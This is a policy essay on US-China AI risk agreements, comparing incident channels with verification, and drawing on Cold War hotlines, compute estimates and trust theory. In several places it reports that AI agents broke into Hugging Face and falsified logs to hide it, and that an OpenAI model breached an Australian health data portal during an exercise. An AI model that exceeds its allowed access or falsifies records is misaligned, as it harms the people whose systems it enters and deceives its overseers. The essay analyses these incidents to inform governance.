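# International agreements on AI risk: preventing incidents or building verified trust

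## The two aims and the terms needed to compare them

International agreements on AI risk are arrangements by which governments try to limit the harm advanced AI could do across borders. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, which are far ahead of every other country in building it. Both governments see AI as a source of wealth and military power, but also as dangerous. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed shared worries that included attacks on infrastructure, help with building biological weapons, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Neither government intends to stop developing AI, so they have to decide how much to agree on while they compete.

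The two governments can make a narrow agreement, in which each promises to tell the other when something goes badly wrong and is otherwise free to do as it likes. The two presidents took a step of this kind in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The governments can also make a broader agreement that includes limits on what either side builds and a right for each to check the other. The broader agreement would address more of the danger, but each government would have to let a rival inspect places it normally guards.

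In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, practices and bodies through which states manage one problem, with or without a treaty. A regime for AI may aim only at incident avoidance, which means preventing accidents, misreadings and escalation while competition continues. The more ambitious aim is verified mutual trust, in which each side expects the other to keep its commitments, partly because it has been able to check. Inspectors can't see everything, so some of that expectation has to rest on other grounds, such as a record of kept promises. Confidence-building measures can serve either aim. They are modest steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that make intentions or activities easier to understand.

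Checking compliance has two parts, which people often confuse. Monitoring is collecting information about what another party does. Verification is judging, from that information and other evidence, whether the party is keeping a commitment. Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model above a certain size. Satellite photographs of a data centre and readings from its power line are forms of monitoring. They may show that the site ran at full load for three months, but not whether it spent that time on a forbidden training run or on answering customers' questions. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the extent to which states can determine each other's compliance "verifiability", and note that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on it.

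### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants a fight. In a 1978 article on the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis described how steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Sarah Kreps applies the idea to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She writes that states that cannot tell defence from offence assume the worst, and that under enough pressure it can seem rational to strike early rather than face a stronger adversary later.

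A government might train a model to find software flaws so that it can repair the programs that run its power grid. The same model can find flaws in a rival's grid. The rival's officials cannot tell what the model is for, and its owner could change the purpose overnight anyway, so they train their own. Although neither government has planned an attack, the first now faces a foreign system that could black out its cities. It concludes that it was right to start when it did, and builds a stronger model.

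Kreps thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because so little of it can be observed. Countries can count missile silos by satellite, but much of the progress in AI is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters.

American policy on chips shows much the same loop. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that larger was always better. Beijing also has its own reasons to hurry. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Washington approved sales of one advanced chip to China in January 2026, but to protect its domestic chip industry, Beijing told its AI companies to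 hold off buying. Restrictions meant to gain time for safety can give the other side another reason to become self-sufficient.

A pure security dilemma exists only when both sides mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to dominate, its rival's fear is accurate, and better information will not remove it. Much of the disagreement over what AI agreements can achieve is about which of these situations applies.

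### Negative and positive peace

The choice between the two aims resembles the distinction that the peace researcher Johan Galtung drew between negative and positive peace. According to the summary in *Doing Peace* (Tauchnitz, 2025), negative peace is the absence of direct physical violence or war. Positive peace also requires the absence of structural and cultural violence, by which Galtung meant harm that comes from the way a society works, such as oppression, discrimination and extreme inequality. Positive peace is meant to remove the causes of conflict, so that relations between people make violence unlikely.

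Incident avoidance resembles negative peace because it succeeds when certain things do not happen and leaves the rivalry as it was. Verified mutual trust is closer to positive peace because it tries to change the relationship in which crises start. Tauchnitz objects that absence is hard to measure. Nobody can say how many wars the United Nations prevented, because nobody can compare the present with a world that never had it. Incident avoidance has the same problem, since a year without an AI crisis could mean that the hotline worked or that the two countries were lucky.

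The comparison is weaker in other respects. Positive peace is largely about justice, whereas verified trust is only an expectation that a few specific promises will be kept. Two governments could fully satisfy each other's data centre inspectors while both used AI to watch and repress their own citizens, which is not what Galtung meant by positive peace. Negative peace is also an imperfect match for incident prevention, because direct violence normally has a perpetrator, while an AI accident may happen without anyone intending harm.

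Preventing a harm and removing its causes are separate jobs, and a government may be willing to do one without the other. In a 2026 essay for the Kroc Institute, a peace-studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, Peter Quaranto treats prevention as the place to begin. He argues that powerful countries that reject a treaty can still take voluntary steps against unintended escalation, though he also wants far more cooperation than that. Whether these modest steps lead to anything larger is better judged from the record of earlier arms agreements than from the definitions.

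### Three dangers

The case for an agreement that only aims to prevent incidents depends on which danger worries a government most. The most obvious danger is an accident that crosses a border. The likely source is an AI agent, a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that it can carry out many steps of a task without a person approving each one. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither event caused a dispute between the United States and China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave VOA an example of one that might: an accidental AI-driven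 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Such an accident can cause a crisis if one country misreads it. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Leaders can also misread a rival without an accident. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A government convinced that its rival will soon be able to disarm it might attack first, even if that capability is technically unrealistic.

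The last danger is a race that makes both sides careless. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, finds signs of it among companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. By 2025 they allowed between a few days and a few weeks for outside testing before a release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage concedes that better-organised testing explains some of the change. His evidence is about companies, so applying it to governments is an inference, though a natural one.

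Kreps disagrees with him about speed. She thinks the danger lies in a long period before very capable AI arrives, when states guess at each other's progress, and that a faster advance would be safer. Her argument assumes that rivals can observe each other's progress through published evaluations or visible computing capacity. A verification agreement would have to provide much of that visibility, so there is still a case for verification even if she is right about speed.

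An incident channel deals most directly with accidents. A prompt warning lets the other government disconnect a system or look for the intruder, and the sender risks little beyond embarrassment. The channel helps prevent misreading only as far as the recipient believes the message, and a government that had launched a real attack would also call it an accident. The channel does nothing about fears over what a rival is building month by month, because there is no incident to report. It barely affects the race, because it gives no laboratory a reason to test for longer, though talks held alongside it may teach both governments more about the risks, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested in remarks that VOA reported.

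### Computing power and the gap between the frontiers

Agreements that go beyond preventing incidents need something to limit and measure, and most proposals start with training compute. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It labels the Grok 4 figure speculative and lists the compute for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as unknown. Specialists outside the companies often cannot tell how large a training run was.

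Such runs are hard to hide because they need so much hardware. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost 16,000 years to complete 5 × 10²⁶ of them. With 100,000 such chips, the job would take about two months if none of them ever sat idle. At roughly a kilowatt each, the chips alone would draw around 100 megawatts, and they would need buildings, cooling and a grid connection to match, which an outsider might be able to see.

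Companies now use much of their computing power for post-training, the further training of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training made up about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to make up 55 per cent by late 2026. A rule that counted only the initial training run would miss much of the compute used in training.

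The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of sixteen to one. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, so a chip's location doesn't always show who uses it.

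China's AI models are closer to America's than its hardware would lead one to expect. The latest estimate, published by 80,000 Hours in December 2026, is that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, with an average lag of seven months since 2023 and a range of four to fourteen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap in hacking and other computer-security skills between the best model that anyone can download, China's GLM-5.3, and the best that companies keep to themselves.

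Other measures suggest both smaller and larger gaps. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of leading Chinese downloadable models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found a difference of only 3 per cent on one set of tests, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A small difference in score can still represent months of work, so that figure does not contradict the others. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might widen to nine months, as Washington tightened its rules on renting chips and American companies made their models harder to copy. Six to seven months is a fair working estimate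 of the gap, which may be growing.

The gap matters because it seems to show how long the leader could slow down before the follower passed it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that this reading is mistaken, because part of China's capability comes from American chips and models. One route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Based on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind, according to researchers cited by 80,000 Hours. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy, and the lead might last longer than today's gap implies, though nobody has measured how much longer.

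### Four positions

Some analysts would limit agreements to preventing incidents because they doubt the relationship can support more, and McGuire thinks the September 2026 summit may already have come close to what is possible. Others would verify compliance without trusting the other side. They can cite Harack and colleagues, who found, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could check many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. A more hopeful group wants to build trust by combining verification with reassurance, meaning action to convince a rival that one does not intend to exploit it. Sceptics expect neither arrangement to last. They draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's argument, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that checking AI would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets.

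## How incident channels and rules of conduct work

Governments have two main tools for preventing incidents without settling their wider rivalry. An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn the other when something has gone wrong. Rules of conduct govern how ships, aircraft or other systems behave near a rival's, so that less goes wrong. Neither tool requires inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on both for much of the Cold War.

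### From detection to review

A warning about an AI incident passes through many hands before it does any good, and it can fail at each of them.

Before a government can send a warning, someone has to notice the incident, most likely at the company that runs the system. This is hard when the system hides what it does. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents falsified logs, and an engineer who checked only those logs might have seen nothing odd. The size of that intrusion is also uncertain, because VOA took its figure of nearly 700 agents from Reuters, not from OpenAI's own account. If the victim notices before the company does, the government that should have sent the warning learns of the incident from a foreign ministry's complaint.

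The company must then tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without a duty and a deadline, a company has reason to wait, because its engineers want to understand what happened and its lawyers would rather say nothing until they do. If the duty is very broad, officials can receive hundreds of trivial reports and miss a serious one.

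Officials next need a threshold for deciding whether the incident is serious enough to report to the other government. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's threshold could allow a warning while the agent was still exploring the systems it had entered, but it could also produce so many notices that nobody treated them as urgent. Chan's might delay a warning until after a hospital had shut down, when the hospital's government would already know.

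Two levels of notice would help with this. Technical offices could exchange routine reports and keep the urgent line for emergencies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Sending the warning is a political choice. Officials who send it admit that a domestic company lost control of its product, and they tell a rival something about what that product can do. If the other side seems not to have noticed the incident, staying silent appears to carry little risk. Silence can be very damaging if the other side finds out later, but by then a different official may have to explain it.

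The message has to be specific, because a network engineer at the other end needs to know which machines the agent reached, how to recognise its traffic and how to cut it off. A foreign intelligence service could also use those details to learn about the model, or about how the sender watches its own networks. Triolo thinks the durability of a channel would depend on how the two sides protect such information. A vague message is safer to send, but the recipient can do little with it. The vocabulary is also unsettled. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and has announced that both leaders agreed to use the term, while Chinese statements still use "artificial intelligence".

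The recipient then has to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in a government network and think there is a 10 per cent chance that Washington put it there on purpose. Washington tells them it was an accident. If Washington would send that message after 80 per cent of real accidents but only 40 per cent of deliberate intrusions, the officials should lower their estimate to about 5 per cent. If it would send the message equally often in both cases, they have learned nothing and should stay at 10 per cent.

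Although the numbers are invented, they illustrate why a message should include working instructions for removing the agent. An attacker can easily call an intrusion an accident, but explaining how to end it would mean losing access. Such instructions are therefore more convincing than an apology, as well as more useful. They are not proof, since an attacker with a second way in might give up the first.

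Both sides now have to act. The recipient can disconnect the affected machines while the sender shuts the agent down at its source. Either step could cause alarm if nobody explains it, because a government that expects a cyberattack might also start disconnecting networks. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to a notice.

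After an incident, the two sides should compare what happened with what they had agreed and adjust the threshold or the procedure. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on the agenda for the November talks from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, makes a good case for this step. Without notifications, there is no record of cases from which to work out how the risks develop. A review fails when it becomes a search for someone to blame, because officials who expect that will report less next time.

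### What the Cold War agreements required

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to send urgent messages to Moscow by commercial telegraph. A courier collected them, and Dobrynin later recalled that the embassy could only pray the young man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, retells the story to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Hotline Agreement in 1963.

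The 1963 hotline was a direct line for written messages between Washington and Moscow. Leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, among other crises. It let them communicate quickly, but the agreement did not oblige either side to send a message about any particular event.

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to render it harmless. Each country also had to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.

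Perhaps the most useful clause for AI is a lesser-known one, in which the two governments promised to tell each other if their early-warning systems picked up unidentified objects, or signs of interference with those systems, that could raise the risk of nuclear war. This applied even when neither side knew who was responsible. Under a similar clause in an AI agreement, a government could be asked to report an unfamiliar AI agent in its own networks before deciding whom to blame. The agent's owner might then recognise it and switch it off. The channel would also depend less on the responsible side confessing, because the victim could report the incident first.

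Ruhl proposes an AI version of the 1971 agreement that could include notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. Notices of training runs would be harder to check than notices of missile launches. Radar can detect a launch, so the other side would soon discover a false or missing notice. A training run takes place inside a building, and a government that receives three notices cannot tell whether there were four runs. When Ruhl wrote, a presidential order required American companies to report major training runs to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

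The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules of conduct for the American and Soviet navies, whose warships had been following each other closely and sometimes aimed weapons at each other or manoeuvred to force the other to turn away. The agreement still allowed surveillance, but ships doing it had to stay far enough away to avoid a risk of collision. It banned mock attacks, in which a crew trained its guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes on a passing ship. Aircraft commanders had to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. Each navy also had to broadcast a warning, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any activity that would endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas.

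Officers from the two sides met every year to review what had happened. They were sailors who understood the manoeuvres, and they could argue about a near miss without asking their presidents to settle it. In effect, the agreement included a review step, which the 1963 hotline lacked.

Specialists in both countries have since taken the agreement as a model. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, called it a success that could guide how the US and China manage their competition. The US National Security Commission on AI suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Ruhl discloses that the fund he manages paid for a study that developed the American proposal. He also concedes that the effect of hotlines is hard to measure, partly because governments keep most crisis messages secret.

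The comparison with AI has a clear limit, because one side may hold nearly all the evidence about an incident involving an AI agent. When two ships nearly collide, both captains see it happen and each has a record of where the ships were. They may disagree about whose fault it was, but not about whether it happened.

### The lines between the American and Chinese militaries

The United States and China already have crisis lines, and their record is mixed. Ruhl lists two publicly known ones: a hotline between the capitals, dating from 1998, and a telephone link between the two militaries, dating from 2008. Officers also meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. In 2014 the two governments added rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft.

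These arrangements are weaker than the 1972 agreement. The 1998 maritime agreement set up consultations but contained no detailed rules for captains. The 2014 memorandum of understanding has detailed rules, but they are voluntary. The 1972 agreement was binding, so a Soviet captain who ignored its rules put his country in breach of it.

In April 2001, three years after the maritime consultations began, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In August 2022, China cancelled the consultations after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until 2024. According to Ruhl, Chinese officials ignored the crisis lines during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States.

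In one encouraging case, American defence officials learned in 2020 that Chinese commanders seriously feared a surprise attack. According to Ruhl, Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the military line to reassure his Chinese counterpart, and allegedly promised to call ahead if the United States were ever going to attack. The Chinese side had no way to check that promise, so any effect it had must have come from who made it and from the fact that he called at all.

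The US and Chinese militaries have used their channels often lately. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, describes maritime safety meetings in Hawaii in May and Shanghai in November, where officers reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Such meetings are useful, but the maritime talks stopped in 2022 just as tension over Taiwan rose, so regular meetings in a calm year are weak evidence that they will continue in a tense one.

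Ruhl, by contrast, thinks China's silence is a reason to work harder on the habit of answering. He may be right, but the silence still means that an AI channel would begin with a problem that no technical design can fix.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing reported by SCMP (2026).

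The summit also produced the phrase "strategic stability", which both governments used to describe the relationship they wanted. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two official accounts and found that the governments meant different things by it. The White House presented a package of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. She calls the ambiguity mutually useful, which may well be true for a summit statement, but it would be dangerous in a rule for when a duty officer must send an alert.

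According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, US and Chinese trade negotiators had by then taken over most of the coordination on AI. They met often, which made theirs the steadiest line of communication available. The analysis also predicted that the AI talks would move towards trade questions such as export controls. So far, this has not happened with the incident channel. Chip export controls were not discussed when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

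The AI dialogue is still tied to trade, though. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the first AI dialogue was part of the September round of trade talks. A tariff dispute that stopped those talks could also stop the AI dialogue, much as the Taiwan dispute stopped the maritime meetings.

The two presidents approved the channel during Xi's visit to Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, gives it one sentence, and the White House fact sheet covers it almost as briefly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what kind of notice each side would give.

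Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he describes it as a guard against shared risks and against "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, which would go somewhat beyond avoiding incidents. However, EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not include those topics.

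Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. When reporters in Shenzhen asked Trump what minimal safeguards would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

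Bessent made a more specific announcement than Trump did the same day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers much more than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but VOA found that none of the written statements released after the talks included it. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, with no reference to military decisions.

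As a rule of conduct, the military understanding is very loose. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, another Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer weighed a decision or just followed the software's recommendation, whereas a Soviet captain could see whether an American gun was pointing at his ship. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits are clearly defined.

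The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report on udn, said that the two sides had confirmed the 27th. On the 24th, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the November meeting as upcoming and suggested that a later one should cover what developers must do before they release a system. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting on the 27th took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

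By mid-November the public statements had settled almost none of the steps. They did not define a reportable incident, specify who would staff the channel, or set out what either side should do after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to settle which incidents governments must report, how fast, with what information, and what would happen if one of them failed to report. The last item is the hardest because a government cannot punish a missing report unless it discovers the incident by some other means.

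### The Medicare breach, if it had happened in China

A real case shows how much the missing details matter. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Australia and the United States are allies, and the matter became a domestic scandal rather than a security crisis.

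If the model had entered a Chinese government health portal instead, and the September channel had already existed, OpenAI would still have had to notice what its agent was doing. If its staff were watching the exercise for test scores, they might have missed that one of the websites belonged to a foreign government. The portal's Chinese operator might have found the intruder first, and would have known only that someone was using an American company's software to read restricted pages.

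If OpenAI had noticed the breach and told Washington within a day, whether Washington had to disclose it would have depended on the threshold for reporting. The breach plainly meets Triolo's test of unauthorised access, but it fails Chan's because it caused no serious physical or economic harm. Under a harm threshold, Washington could have kept its promise without disclosing the breach.

Even under the stricter rule, some officials would have made ordinary bureaucratic arguments for waiting, and they could have made them in good faith. The portal held statistics, nobody had been harmed, and the two governments were in the middle of trade negotiations. An early notice would also have given Beijing an embarrassing story about an American company.

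If Washington had sent a notice anyway, it would have named the portal, given the times of access and explained how to close the gap. Chinese engineers could have checked most of that against their own server records within hours, but not the claim that mattered most to their superiors: that the agent had strayed during an exercise and no American agency had sent it. The evidence for that would have been in OpenAI's instructions to the agent and the logs of the exercise, which Beijing would probably have asked to see. Washington would probably have refused or supplied a summary.

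The lack of proof might not have mattered much if the notice had come in June, because an intelligence service does not usually report its own intrusion the next day and explain how to close the hole. If the notice had come in September, when Australia learned of its breach, Chinese officials would have had three months to find the agent and draw their own conclusions. The delay itself would have looked like evidence of intent, even though the technical facts were the same. A deadline for company reports may therefore help the channel more than anything the presidents say to each other.

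If the agent instead belonged to a Chinese company and the portal were American, American officials would have at least as much trouble believing that no Chinese agency was involved.

### Whether an incident channel is enough

An incident channel appeals to governments that distrust each other because each discloses one event at a time, in words it chooses, and admits no foreign inspectors to its data centres. Each also has a selfish reason to take part, since both gain when an accident does not turn into a war. Washington and Moscow, for example, kept their hotline while each aimed thousands of nuclear warheads at the other.

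It may also be the most the two governments will accept, as Chris McGuire suspects. At a panel covered by VOA, he said that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Chan told AFP, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump finds it easier to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. Trump's support for talks therefore looks fragile, since a smaller lead might make him less confident.

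People who favour a narrow agreement can point out that a failed attempt at a broader one could end the dialogue altogether. If the United States demanded inspections and China refused, for example, the dispute could leave them without a channel to use when an AI agent does something it shouldn't. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim for now is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

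An incident channel relies on honest reporting, but the incidents a government most wants to hide, such as a failure in a secret military programme, are the ones its rival would most want to hear about. Lying about an intrusion into someone else's network is risky because the victim often has evidence of its own. But an accident that stays inside the country where it started, such as a model nearly escaping a laboratory's control, leaves no record on foreign servers. The channel will probably never carry news of such an accident unless the government concerned wants to share the lesson.

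Another objection is that the channel does nothing about the AI race. Supporters accept this, but reply that a fire brigade is worth having even if it does not stop people from building with wood. Their reply is weaker if incidents become more frequent. If companies keep cutting testing time, the trend Miles Brundage described, while agents become more capable and more numerous, the channel will have more incidents to deal with each year. Officials will have less time for each, and a system that works for two notices a month could break down at twenty a day.

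The dialogue that accompanies the channel might help a little. If the two sides compare how they test models before release, as Bessent expected, each could adopt the other's better methods without giving up any advantage it cares about. Chan, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even these.

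A channel could also make leaders overconfident. A president who believes one call can clear up any misunderstanding may let agents run closer to a rival's systems than he otherwise would. There is no good evidence on how often this happens. Washington and Beijing have a history of ignored calls, which is at least a reason not to rely on the line.

A channel is worth having despite these objections, because it costs little to run and preventing a single crisis would far outweigh that cost. But the objections do limit when a channel is enough on its own. It is enough when the recipient can confirm the important parts of a message in its own networks, as Chinese engineers could have confirmed which pages the agent had opened. When the dispute is about intent and the proof is in the sender's files, the recipient must either see some of those files or rely on what it already believed about the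 sender.

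## How rival states come to trust each other

A government that cannot check a rival's account of an incident relies on what it already believes about that rival. Such beliefs can change a great deal. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and today neither prepares for war with the other. Scholars disagree about how rivals come to trust each other, and the answer affects how much a government should expect inspections to achieve.

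### What it means to trust a rival

The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as an estimate of what a rival wants. To trust a state is to believe that it is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and to mistrust it is to believe that it "prefers to exploit one's cooperation" (quoted in an essay on E-International Relations). An American official can trust China in this sense without liking it, as long as the official thinks Beijing would rather see both countries hold back than gain an advantage by cheating. Trust also comes in degrees, since the official might think this 30 or 90 per cent likely and might revise that estimate after seeing new evidence.

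Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, objects that anyone who relies only on the other side's self-interest isn't really trusting it. He cites the philosopher Martin Hollis, who wrote that such reasoning would make trust "a merely practical question". In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Wheeler and his colleague Ken Booth start instead from uncertainty, which they hold is present in all human relations and especially in international politics. If they are right, no number of inspection reports can settle what a rival intends, and trust concerns what the evidence leaves uncertain. Adler and Barnett, in *Security Communities*, similarly define trust as "believing despite uncertainty".

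The two definitions lead to different expectations of inspectors. If trust is an estimate of how likely a rival is to keep its word, inspectors can raise it by reporting that the rival has done so. If trust means going ahead without proof, a government that insists on checking everything does not yet trust its rival.

Some politicians think rival states can reach agreements without trust. The E-International Relations essay describes former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak's view that every leader will protect his own state's interests, so negotiators should simply look for a deal that benefits both sides. This approach works well for an exchange that both sides complete on the same day, but less well for a promise to hold back for ten years, because each side's interests may change in the meantime.

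### When both sides would rather hold back

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's story of men hunting a stag. They will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, yet a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave has reason to leave first.

Two states deciding whether to race for more capable AI could be in the same position. The table gives one state's payoffs. The numbers are invented for illustration, and higher is better.

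| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose neither state can see the other's choice until it is too late to respond, and let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice only if p is more than 2/3. A state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 per cent should therefore race. If the rival reasons in the same way, each gets 2, although both would have got 4, their best result, by holding back.

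If a cheated state has a probability d of finding out in time to restart its own programme, and so getting 2 instead of 0, it can cooperate with less confidence in its rival. The minimum probability it must assign to its rival's cooperation falls to 2(1 − d) / (1 + 2(1 − d)), which is 1/3 when d is 0.75. This counts only the protection that detection gives the victim. If a cheater caught in time also gets 2 instead of 3, the minimum falls further, to 2/9 with the same d.

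Jervis also concluded, without the arithmetic, that a state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to act on its first suspicion. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until a troublemaker in Europe had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and would already be in serious danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs. Americans had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union get slightly ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe. People today disagree in much the same way about how much a few months' lead in AI is worth.

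A state can also encourage restraint by making its rival safer. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles better, because a Soviet government that did not fear losing them in a surprise attack would be less inclined to fire first. An AI equivalent might be to help a rival repair weaknesses in its power grid. The helper would, however, give up some of its ability to threaten the rival.

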